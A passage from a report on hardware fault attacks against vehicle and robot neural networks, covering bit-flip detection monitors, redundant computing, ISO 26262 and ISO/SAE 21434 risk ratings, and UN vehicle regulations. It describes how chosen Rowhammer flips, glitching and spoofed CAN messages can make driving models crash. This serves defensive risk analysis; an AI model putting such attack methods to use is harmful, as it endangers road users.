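BARE-AI uses broader statistics, such as the share of zeros in each layer's output. A small classifier on the chip decides whether the pattern looks abnormal, and software then moves suspicious weights back towards normal values. Rahaman and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98% for vision models and between 74% and 95% for language models, in tests that included adaptive attacks. Recovery was nearly complete for vision models but partial for language models. This may be a problem for robots, since many VLA models are built on a language model.

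The monitor adds less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to computing time (about 6% in a lighter configuration). These overheads don't grow with the number of flips. Detection accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't show how often a car would stop for no reason.

### Doing the calculation more than once

Wan and colleagues tested repeated calculation and several alternatives in the Autoware driving system by flipping bits during calculations.

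| Protection | Reaction time | Distance needed to avoid an obstacle | Extra energy for the driving computer | Errors that still affect the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | 5.00 m | None | 46.5% |
| Detecting unusual outputs | 245 ms | 5.47 m | 33% | 24.2% |
| Calculating twice on one computer | 347 ms | 6.05 m | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three computers that vote | 164 ms | 5.00 m | 170% | 0% |
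| Duplicate computer with saved checkpoints | 610 ms | 7.56 m | 92% | 0% |
| Vulnerability-adaptive protection | 173 ms | 5.05 m | 4% | 0% |

With three computers that vote, the car can keep driving without delay when one is faulty, because the other two outvote it. But this setup raised the driving computer's power use from 175 to 473 watts and cut the test vehicle's driving time per charge from 7.7 to 5.6 hours. Two computers use less power, but when they disagree, the car can't determine which is right and has to repeat the calculation or use another fallback. Checkpoints let the system return to an earlier saved state, but saving and restoring these states caused most of the delay in the table.

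A detector that looks for unusual outputs can also reject correct ones. One such detector sometimes replaced a real sudden change with an average of recent values. In one program near the end of the processing chain, false alarms like this caused 97.3% of the protection's failures. Emergency braking is also a sudden change, so this kind of detector could suppress it.

Wan and colleagues propose vulnerability-adaptive protection, which uses different methods for different parts of the software. Perception and localization need a lot of computing but tolerate random errors well, so the design protects them with the low-overhead detector. Planning and control are more sensitive to errors but need much less computing, so the design runs them on duplicate hardware and saves their recent messages so they can restart quickly.

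On a simulated drone, the same design cut mission failures from 12.2% to zero and shortened endurance by 0.7%. Calculating everything twice shortened endurance by 23%, because a drone that reacts more slowly has to fly more slowly. Adding two computers reduced it by less than 4%, despite their weight and power use.

The zeros in these results apply only to random errors during calculations, because Wan and colleagues assumed that ECC protected the memory. If a weight is wrong in memory, a computer that calculates twice from the same copy gets the same wrong answer both times. Comparing the results of separate computers with separate memories would reveal the error, unless the attacker had corrupted both in the same way. Adaptive protection also protects perception the least, which makes sense for accidental errors, but the deliberately chosen bit flips in the openpilot tests did their damage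 in perception.

### An independent system that can brake or limit motion

All the protections described so far are meant to keep the driving computer working correctly. An independent safety system is a backup for when they fail. It stops or limits the machine when the machine's movement becomes dangerous, whether the cause is a flipped bit, a glitch or an ordinary mistake by an intact network.

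openpilot's built-in checks are only partly independent, because the planner works from the network's own outputs. In Schmedding and colleagues' tests, its alerts became rarer as the corrupted weights became more important. A separate warning for very sharp steering became more common, but it still appeared in fewer than 4% of drives. These checks need little computing, but their only response is to alert the driver and hand back control, which wouldn't help in a car without a driver.

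An emergency brake with its own sensor and computer is a better safeguard. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, though, it helped much more against a wrong distance than against a wrong road curvature. Braking can't return a car to its lane, so steering needs its own limits, such as a maximum turning rate at high speed. These limits must be loose enough to let the car swerve around an obstacle. An independent brake can also stop the car for no reason, which is dangerous in fast traffic.

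A separate controller can cap a robot arm's speed, whatever the model commands. Lowering the cap from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts the arm's maximum kinetic energy by a factor of 16, but some movements then take four times as long. A designer can reduce this delay by applying the cap only when a sensor detects a person nearby, but then safety depends on that sensor. The arm can still pinch someone at low speed, so the motor's force needs a limit too.

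The safety system also needs protection against faults. If it shares a power supply with the driving computer, one voltage glitch could disturb both. In the tests with the PX4 autopilot, glitches suppressed the fail-safe. A separate board and power supply make such an attack harder. For an arm bolted to the floor, a fence gives protection that doesn't depend on electronics.

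## How is the risk rated, and do the ratings hold for deliberate faults?

Every protection costs money, uses energy or slows reactions, so a carmaker has to decide which risks justify one. Engineers use ISO 26262 to estimate how often electronics will fail by accident, and ISO/SAE 21434 to estimate how hard an attack would be. A flipped bit in a neural network that drives a car can fall under either standard, and the two ratings may be very different.

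### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Under ISO 26262, a team lists the ways a function could malfunction and gives each hazardous event three scores. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes the scales.

| Score | What it measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possible harm to people | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries |
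| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters | E0, almost never | E4, very frequently |
| Controllability | Whether an average driver could avoid the harm | C0, generally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

If none of the scores is zero, their sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum needs only ordinary quality management.

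Suppose a network steers a car out of its lane on a freeway. The crash could be fatal (3), freeway driving is common (4), and without a driver nobody can correct the error (3), so the event is rated ASIL D. In a driver-assistance system, the team might argue that the driver can often correct the steering, which would lower the rating to ASIL C. Schildbach notes that automated cars generally get the worst controllability score.

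The exposure and controllability scores can be too low when a fault is deliberate. For a fatal, uncontrollable malfunction that matters only in a very rare situation (E1), the scores add up to 7, or ASIL A. That rating makes sense for an accidental fault, which is unlikely to coincide with the rare situation, but an attacker can wait for that situation to occur. An attacker can also choose faults that leave the driver little time to react, as the steering flips in the openpilot simulations did. Schildbach lists security among the matters that ISO 26262 leaves out.

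### Ten failures in a billion hours

Engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For ASIL B to D, the hardware part of the standard, in the edition published by ISO (2018), offers these targets:

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
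| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of dangerous random hardware failures | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that can't directly cause the hazard, either because they are harmless or because a safety mechanism handles them. The latent-fault metric measures how many of those faults would be noticed before a second failure made them dangerous. A broken error-correction circuit is a typical latent fault, since it does no harm until a bit flips.

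*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (2016) combines the numbers in a power-steering example. The chip that drives the steering motor has a dangerous failure mode with a rate of 28 FIT. A check on the motor current catches 90% of these failures and cuts the power, which leaves 2.8 FIT. The calculation then adds the chance that the check itself has failed, and does the same for every other part.

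Ten FIT is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have three or four such failures a year between them.

The standard gives 10 FIT as one possible source for a target, and only at the strictest level. According to its text, such values "do not have an absolute significance" but help to compare a new design with existing ones. Finished systems usually do far better than the targets, according to Schildbach. Researchers sometimes treat 10 FIT as a hard limit, however. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a study of how to find dangerous bits in machine-learning programs, states that the standard allows no more.

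The calculation also assumes that failures are random and mostly independent. Analysts can usually stop at pairs of faults because three independent failures at once are so unlikely, and *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) confirms that most analyses do. But if an attacker hammers memory until three bits flip in one block, the three flips are a single event with a single cause. Even for accidental faults, analysts tend to treat correlated events as independent, according to the power-steering article.

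### A random flip and a chosen one

Zhao and colleagues cite a figure of over 53 billion places where a double bit flip could hit a production driving model. Suppose that 1,000 of them are hazardous. The chance that a random double flip hits one is

1,000 ÷ 53,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000019,

or about 2 in 100 million. Suppose also that uncorrected double flips reach the weights at a rate of 100 FIT. The rate of hazardous flips is then about 0.000002 FIT, or five million times below the ASIL D target. An attacker who can choose the location hits a hazardous one every time.

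Both inputs are uncertain. Counting only the roughly 2.9 billion bit pairs within single weights raises the chance to only about 3 in 10 million. The assumed 1,000 dangerous locations matters more and is probably much too low. When Schmedding and colleagues flipped two random bits in one of openpilot's weights, 0.1% of drives ended in an accident. If that share holds generally, millions of locations are dangerous.

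At 0.1%, the same 100 FIT of double flips would cause accidents at 0.1 FIT, still a hundredth of the target. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, chosen flips caused collisions in 85.5% of drives. The gap between random and chosen flips is then a factor of several hundred instead of tens of millions, though the two studies used different set-ups. With either estimate, the computer could comfortably meet the failure-rate target for this type of fault and still crash the car in most drives under attack. A hardware failure rate can't be used to predict how often someone will decide to attack.

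### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a team rates an attack's impact and feasibility, then combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares how these methods treat attacks on hardware.

The simplest method considers only where the attacker must be. An attack over a network is highly feasible, and one that needs physical access has very low feasibility. The second method multiplies four scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry uses to grade security flaws:

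*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*.

Here *V* stands for the access route, *C* for complexity, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs and *U* for whether a user has to take part. Physical access sets *V* to 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91. A value of *E* up to 1.05 is rated very low. Both methods therefore give every physical attack the lowest rating, no matter how weak the chip is.

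The third method adds up points for what the attacker needs.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

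A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The choice of method can determine whether a company acts on a risk. For an attack with severe impact, the standard's example table gives a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce only risks rated 3 or higher. Breier and Hou applied the methods to an invented but typical gateway computer with an open debugging port that exposed a secret shared by every car of the same type. The first two methods gave that port a risk value of 1.

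### Two attacks, scored

Breier and Hou score a voltage glitch on an authorization check, the kind of attack that worked on Tesla's driving computers. They don't score Rowhammer, so the Rowhammer rows below are estimates from the same points table, for an attacker who already has a program running on the driving computer.

| Attack | Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
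|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch on a bench | First to try it | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14, medium |
| Glitch on a bench | Follows a published method | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8, high |
| Glitch on a stranger's car | Follows a published method | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 18, medium |
| Rowhammer, public weights | First to try it | 17 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 26, very low |
| Rowhammer, public weights | Follows a published method | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8, high |
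| Rowhammer, secret weights | Follows a published method | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 15, medium |

The first Rowhammer attacker gets 17 points for time because no published GPU attack has targeted a vehicle's computer, and 8 for expertise because the work requires specialists in both memory and neural networks. A later attacker who repeats the method still has to search each vehicle's memory for weak cells, but that search took four days in the GPUThor study, which earns only 1 point for time.

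Neither set of scores covers a complete attack. The Rowhammer scores leave out the break-in that put the program on the computer, which may be the hardest part. The glitch scores cover only getting past the check. To crash a stranger's Tesla, the attacker would also have to get the computer to accept altered weights and probably hide a device on the board. If an expert took up to six months to develop this attack, the total would be 17 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 37, well within the very low range. If someone then published a method that took a week to apply, the total would drop to 21, which is in the low range.

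Whether someone has already worked out the attack affects the rating most. In Breier and Hou's table, an electromagnetic attack on a start-up or update check falls from 27 points to 11 once a method is public, even though the chip is unchanged. Because cars often stay on the road for well over a decade, they recommend rating hardware attacks from the start as if the attacker were repeating a known method. They would also give a chip no credit for resisting such attacks until there is evidence that it does.

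### How likely is an attack?

Those who take the threat seriously point to falling costs, computers that run several functions at once, and attacks that now defeat error correction. Sceptics reply that attackers need the model's weights or physical access, that nobody has reported such an attack in the wild, and that anyone who already runs code in a vehicle has easier options.

The tools are affordable, but their price has a limited effect on feasibility. Liu and colleagues put voltage and clock glitching equipment at $50 to $600, laser equipment at $500 to more than $50,000, and electromagnetic equipment at $4,000 to more than $10,000. Breier and Hou say electromagnetic equipment starts at only a few hundred dollars. In the points table, replacing specialized equipment with standard equipment saves an attacker 4 points, while a published method that cuts the work from six months to one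 saves 13.

Shared computers are a better reason for concern. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards putting braking and steering (ASIL D), perception (ASIL B) and entertainment (no ASIL) on the same hardware. ISO 26262 allows this if the team can show that a less critical program won't disturb a more critical one. One of the measures Schildbach lists is a memory protection unit, which stops a program from reading or writing another program's memory. Rowhammer gets around such access checks, so the usual argument for separation is incomplete unless the programs' data is also physically far apart. It is unclear how many cars this affects. Andreasyan and colleagues analyse the industry's direction but don't survey it, and Tesla keeps entertainment on a separate computer.

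The claim about error correction is true but narrow, because GPUThor bypassed error correction on one model of workstation card, with a single silent miscorrection. Breier and Hou note that researchers have mostly shown such memory effects on hardware other than automotive microcontrollers. They also report successful fault attacks on ASIL D microcontrollers with lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. A glitch in a shared power supply may disturb both cores in the same way, so protection against accidental faults doesn't necessarily work against attackers.

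The attacker's need for the weights, which sceptics cite, is a fairly weak obstacle. The weights for openpilot are public, and the Tesla attack exposed the key that decrypts Tesla's networks. Breier and Hou would count secret information as public if an attacker could recover it from a second-hand unit. Some attacks, such as FrameFlip, don't need the weights.

Glitching is worth considering even though the need for physical access makes it unlikely that a stranger would glitch a moving car. People leave cars unattended, take them to workshops, resell them and break them up for parts. The attacker may also be the owner, for instance someone who wants to remove a speed limit. Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on automotive components. In all ten, the researchers had the unit in their possession. In eight, the attack either exposed a secret or firmware useful against other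 units, or defeated a check that other protections depend on. None of the ten targeted a neural network's calculations.

There seems to be no public report of a criminal corrupting a vehicle's neural network with a hardware fault. That absence deserves some weight in rating the risk, although a restart can erase the evidence of an attack. Glitching has spread beyond chip laboratories. Liu and colleagues' list of real hacks includes a modified Nintendo Switch and a SpaceX Starlink terminal, both locked devices that somebody wanted to open. It is harder to see who would profit from corrupting a driving network.

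The sceptics' best argument is that an intruder has easier options. Breier and Hou define this precisely, saying that one attack makes another irrelevant if it can cause at least as much harm and is no harder in any of the five factors. For example, a fault attack that only forces a computer to restart adds nothing if the same attacker can silence the computer by flooding its CAN connection with messages.

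*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attack that doesn't change any neural network weights. The attacker records normal CAN traffic and uses it to predict the car's next reported position in the lane, then replaces the real report with the prediction plus a small offset that gradually grows. The steering corrects for an error that isn't there, so the car drifts in the opposite direction to the offset.

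The car ended up 1.25 metres off course, past the lane edge at 0.9 metres, and stayed outside the lane for 9.21 seconds. Seven monitoring systems raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time during the attack, compared with a normal false-alarm rate of 1%. The attack's feasibility is rated high because it needs no design data, while an earlier type that does is rated low. These results come from a simulation of a very light vehicle at 20 km/h, but thieves already steal real cars with cheap devices that inject CAN messages.

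An attacker can't always use the easier option, though. The attack by ud din and Ahmed has to be carried out from between the lane sensor and the steering computer, and a minor program on the driving computer may not have that position. It also relies on CAN messages that carry no proof of origin. If a manufacturer adds authentication, it will block false messages from elsewhere but not commands based on a corrupted network, because the legitimate computer sends them. Breier and Hou therefore advise rating the harder attack again once the easier one is blocked.

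A thief or saboteur has little reason to use bit flips against most cars today. Glitching the computer from a parked car, or a second-hand one, to extract its keys and software is the most credible of these hardware attacks, since researchers have done it on real driving computers. Rowhammer against a driving network is less likely for now, but one published demonstration on a vehicle's computer would raise its rating considerably.

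### What fault-injection tests can prove

Manufacturers can also test a system by causing faults on purpose, which works well for checking a particular protection. For example, ISO counts a fault that can occur at any time as covered only if the car detects it and reacts before the fault becomes dangerous, and a test can directly measure how long the car takes.

Random tests can also support a failure-rate target. Suppose random flips reach a network's weights at 1,000 FIT and the target is 10 FIT. The team then has to show that fewer than 1% of flips are hazardous. If *n* random tests produce no hazard, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 tests without a hazard are enough. The DriveFI study injected about 5,000 random faults and none caused a hazard. By the same rule, the hazardous share is below about 0.06% for the kinds of fault it sampled.

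The same tests are almost no use for estimating an attacker's chances. If 1,000 of 53 billion locations are hazardous, a tester would need an average of 53 million random tests to find one. At a minute per test, that would take a single simulator about 100 years, and testing every location would take about 100,000 years. Andreasyan and colleagues call exhaustive testing of complex automotive chips "prohibitively expensive". They suggest training a program to choose each fault based on earlier results, but they haven't tried it.

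A guided search can reduce the number of tests. BinFI relies on a property of most neural-network calculations, which is that a larger input error produces a larger output error. If flipping one bit of a number leaves the final answer unchanged, flipping a less significant bit in the same direction should too. The tester can therefore start in the middle of the number and rule out half of the remaining bits after each test, which takes about five tests for 32 bits. Across eight machine-learning programs, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits with about a fifth of the work of testing every bit.

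The BinFI paper considers it acceptable to miss 0.44% of critical bits because accidental flips are rare. But in a program with 100,000 critical bits, the search would miss 440, and an attacker may need only one. BinFI also covers only errors during calculations and assumes that the weights are intact, so it doesn't address the attacks on openpilot or robot models.

A search that finds a hazard proves that the weakness exists, at least in the simulator, but finding nothing may only mean that the search was poor. A manufacturer that tried only sign-bit flips in openpilot's most important weights would have got reassuring results, yet Zhao and colleagues' search of the same network found flips that caused a collision in most drives.

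Test results usually become part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Geissler and colleagues built a partial one for image classifiers that limit their internal values. For each type of fault, they define the risk as

*P*(failure) × [(1 − *P*(detection)) + (1 − *P*(mitigation))] × severity,

and add up the results. Their fault-injection tests supply the detection and mitigation figures. The argument also rests on stated assumptions, including that someone can supply the probability of a fault, that the simulated faults are realistic, and that a backup exists for errors the software can't correct.

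The researchers chose the fault locations at random, so the argument holds for accidental faults, but an attacker would undermine it. The probability of a fault would depend on the attacker's intentions, and the detection rate would drop if the attacker chose bit flips that kept every value within its limits. Measuring that drop requires a new search by testers who know about the defence, like the one Gao and colleagues ran on robot models.

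Testing against attackers is more conclusive when the target is small. A start-up check is a single decision, so a laboratory can glitch it tens of thousands of times, as Kühnapfel and colleagues did with Tesla's. For such checks, Breier and Hou want test results from hardware that matches the production version, including the attack's success rate and repeatability. They don't accept a description of the countermeasure as evidence. In one case they cite, designers had protected an encryption circuit with a check for single wrong bits, and a laser defeated the check by flipping several neighbouring bits at once.

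No comparable test can rule out hazardous bit flips across all the weights of a driving network. At most, a manufacturer can report how many flips the best available search needed to cause a hazard. That number applies to one version of the model, so the manufacturer must repeat the search after every update that changes the weights.

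## What do the rules for vehicles require?

As of December 2026, UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity imposes the clearest binding duty to consider attacks that flip bits in a neural network's weights. It requires carmakers to assess every relevant risk, which includes these attacks, although it doesn't mention neural networks. Most other vehicle rules rely on similarly general duties, and some are not yet binding.

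| Rule | Subject | Whom it binds | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | Vehicle makers, in places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan | 2021; in the EU, new types from July 2022 and all new vehicles from July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates | Vehicle makers, in places that apply it | 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Nobody yet | Expected at the end of January 2027 |
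| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving | Governments, which must consider adopting it | June 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Makers that seek EU approval | 2022 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems | Carmakers only indirectly | 2024 |
| US Safety Act | Safety standards, defects and recalls | Makers of vehicles and equipment for the US market | 1966 |
| GB 44495-2024 | Cybersecurity | Makers that sell in China | New types from January 2026 |
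| GB 44721:2026 | Automated driving | Makers that sell in China | New types from July 2027 |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Hazards without a malfunction; safety of AI | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them | 2022 and 2024 |

A "new type" is a vehicle design that no authority has approved before.

### How UN Regulation 155 works

UN vehicle regulations take effect through type approval, in which a government authority approves a design before the maker can sell it. The consolidated text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies to cars, trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. It therefore covers ordinary driver assistance as well as automated driving.

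The maker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and an approval for each vehicle type. The management system is the set of processes the maker uses to find, treat and monitor risks, and its certificate lasts up to three years. For the vehicle type approval, the authority checks the maker's risk assessment and other documents, then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

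The authority must focus its sampling on the risks rated high in the assessment, although it may test others. The maker does the rating, so a threat it rates low will probably get little attention. This makes the choice of rating method more important, because some methods in ISO/SAE 21434 give every physical attack the lowest feasibility. The regulation doesn't make that standard compulsory and mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know.

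### The closest threats in the annex

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every maker must consider and mitigations for them. No entry mentions AI models, weights or bit flips in memory, but several resemble the attacks on driving computers.

| Entry | Threat in the annex | Comparable attack | Mitigation in the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1 | Corrupted applications, for example in the entertainment system | A malicious app that runs Rowhammer | Assess and authenticate software and protect its integrity |
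| 19.3 | Extraction of cryptographic keys | The glitching attack on Tesla's computer | Store keys securely |
| 24.1 | Denial of service, for example through faults caused by a flood of messages | Memory errors that stop the computer | Detect the attack and recover |
| 25.1 | Falsified settings of key functions, such as brake data | A changed weight | Access control |
| 32.1 | Manipulated electronic hardware | A glitching device hidden on the board | Prevent and detect unauthorized access |

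Entry 25.1 is the closest match for a flipped weight. Its examples are brake data and the threshold for firing an airbag, which are numbers that determine how a safety function behaves. A weight is also such a number, but a maker could argue that the entry's term "configuration parameters" means settings chosen by an engineer, not millions of learned numbers. The annex also has a broader heading, "Manipulation of vehicle data/code", and a weight is vehicle data. The entries under that heading concern matters such as false mileage and electronic identities, but the annex presents them only as examples.

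### One flipped weight, clause by clause

Suppose a malicious program on a car's driving computer uses Rowhammer to flip the top exponent bit of one weight in main memory, and the car steers out of its lane.

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the maker to identify the vehicle's critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment". A computer that steers the car is plainly a critical element. The assessment has to cover the threats in the annex "as well as any other relevant risk", so the maker can't leave out bit flips just because no entry describes them. The maker could argue that the risk isn't relevant, but that has become harder since researchers flipped bits in GDDR6, the type of memory in Tesla's current driving computer. However, nobody has published such an attack on a vehicle's computer.

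Paragraph 7.3.4 requires the maker to protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified. The annex's mitigation for falsified settings is access control, which Rowhammer bypasses. If a listed mitigation isn't sufficient, the regulation requires the maker to use another appropriate one. Here, that could be error-correcting memory or a regular check of the weights. Paragraph 7.3.6 requires the maker to test that the protection works before applying for approval.

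However, the mitigations only have to be proportionate to the risk. A maker that rates the attack's feasibility very low could record that assessment and add no protection. Under the points method in ISO/SAE 21434, the first Rowhammer attack on a driving network gets a very low feasibility rating, while a copy of a published attack gets a high one. The maker also has to keep the assessment current, checking whether its protections still work as new threats emerge, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. If someone published a working attack on a driving computer, the maker would therefore have to reassess cars it had already sold.

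Enforcement is also weaker for threats outside the annex. The authority must refuse approval if the maker ignored a listed threat, but for an unlisted threat it would first have to decide that the risk was relevant.

The regulation might help an investigator after a crash, because paragraph 7.3.7 requires vehicles to provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attacks. But it doesn't specify which data, and a log of network messages could reveal many attacks but contain no trace of a flipped weight.

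Regulation 155 would probably not apply if a cosmic ray flipped the same bit. Its definition of a threat doesn't require an attacker, but the regulation is about protection from "cyber threats", a term it doesn't define. Entry 30.3 in its annex covers data that loses its integrity when components wear out, but it appears only in the part about systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers.

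The duties fall on the vehicle manufacturer, which limits their effect on openpilot, the system in the simulated attacks. Owners install openpilot on a separate device and connect it to a car that another company made. The carmaker has to secure any environment it provides for aftermarket software, but it doesn't provide the one openpilot runs in.

### What the rule on software updates adds

UN Regulation 156 covers software that a maker installs after a vehicle has left the factory. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in its guide *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit software updates. The agency assesses compliance mainly by auditing the maker's processes.

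The regulation defines software as digital data as well as instructions, so a new set of weights counts as software. The maker must protect updates from tampering and keep a register of software versions with "integrity validation data", such as hashes. These duties would apply directly to an attack that replaced the weight file during an update.

Regulation 156's rules on software updates don't apply to a bit that flips in main memory a week after an update, because the update was correct. A carmaker could compare the weights in memory with the hash it already has to keep, but the regulation doesn't require it to repeat that comparison while the car is driving.

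### The automated-driving rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts, one for each international vehicle agreement: UN Regulation 185 is under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognize each other's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is under the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States and China. The forum also adopted 92 amendments that adapt older regulations to automated vehicles, as reported in *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

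Neither text binds carmakers yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 Agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect in late January 2027, except in countries that have opted out. By contrast, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the global technical regulation, and must explain in writing if it can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator.

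Both texts require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Earlier vehicle rules often set a test with a pass mark. The new ones depend more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of cars on the road, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor may review it under the global technical regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

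Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from driving tests, in simulation, on a track and on roads, and it applies to the network with the weights it had during those tests. A corrupted weight undermines the case because the car is then running a slightly different network that nobody has tested. The case therefore assumes that the weights in memory are still the ones the maker tested, and an assessor could reasonably ask how the maker knows this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that authorities can require demonstrations, audits or further tests to support a claim. They could use that power to ask for fault-injection results.

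### What the new rules require when something fails

An automated driving system has to respond appropriately to failures as well as to normal traffic, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Requirement 6.1.4.2 of Regulation 185 concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", which the regulation doesn't clearly distinguish.

The countries and companies that negotiated the rules are writing a guidance document to explain such terms. One proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would interpret all three to mean any failure in the system's ability to drive under its intended conditions. This would include warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a human driver would notice without a warning signal, and faults within the automated driving system.

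On that reading, a flipped weight that makes the car drive badly is a fault within the system, whether a person or a cosmic ray caused it. The duty applies even if the maker doesn't know the cause, which is an advantage over Regulation 155. But a flip that raises no error is much harder to handle than a broken camera, and the proposal doesn't settle how quickly a car has to detect it.

The draft also contained a stricter requirement, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected that this clause doesn't adequately separate the driving task from the hardware and software as a whole. Read literally, the clause would hold a manufacturer responsible for a collision caused by a random memory error. The Alliance wanted a duty to avoid unreasonable risk instead. It has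 an interest in a looser rule, but its practical point is fair because no manufacturer can rule out every hardware failure.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 the UK listed inconsistencies in Regulation 185, including requirements with no provision for how an authority should assess them. The UK also asked what should happen after a fault has stopped a car, and in particular whether the driving system should stay switched off. If the fault is a flipped weight, a restart would usually repair the damage, but an attacker could flip the weight again.

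### Monitoring and data recording

After approval, the maker has to monitor its cars and report safety problems to the authority. A corrupted weight might become reportable under two further proposals for the guidance document, both described by GlobalAutoRegs. One covers reduced computing capability and any hardware failure that leaves the system unable to perform the whole driving task. The other covers any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, whereas earlier wording required the unit to be "compromised".

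A flipped weight doesn't fit the first category well, because the memory chip still works after a Rowhammer attack and the processor runs as fast as before. The cybersecurity category fits better, particularly with the new wording, under which a maker might have to report a credible threat before any car had been attacked. Both categories depend on somebody noticing the changed weight, and if the car doesn't check its weights, the maker may record only an unexplained swerve.

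The new rules also require data storage, which raises the same difficulty. A typical recorder is the one required by an older regulation, No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, and severe failures. The log shows an investigator whether the system was driving and whether it had detected a failure. A silent error produces no failure entry, so the log would look the same as if an intact network had misjudged the road. Storing a hash of the weights at regular intervals would take little space and let an investigator tell the two apart.

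### Three causes, three standards

Vehicle makers use voluntary standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties. Which standard applies to a wrong turn depends on what caused the turn.

| Why the car left its lane | Main standard |
|---|---|
| The intact network misread the lane markings | ISO 21448 |
| A cosmic ray flipped a weight | ISO 26262, with ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI |
| An attacker flipped the same weight | ISO/SAE 21434 |

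ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that occur when nothing has broken. For instance, low sun may blind a camera, or an object may be missing from the network's training data. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262, so it doesn't apply to a weight altered by a bit flip. It does help engineers establish what the intact network can do, which they need to know before measuring the effect of a fault.

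ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the most relevant of these documents. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles, because neither was written for learned models. An engineer can trace a conventional program's requirements to particular lines of code, but a network's behaviour depends on its training data and on weights that have no individual meaning.

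Its scope covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors, and random hardware errors in the AI parts of the vehicle. Random hardware errors clearly include a weight that flips by accident, but the word "random" excludes flips that an attacker has chosen.

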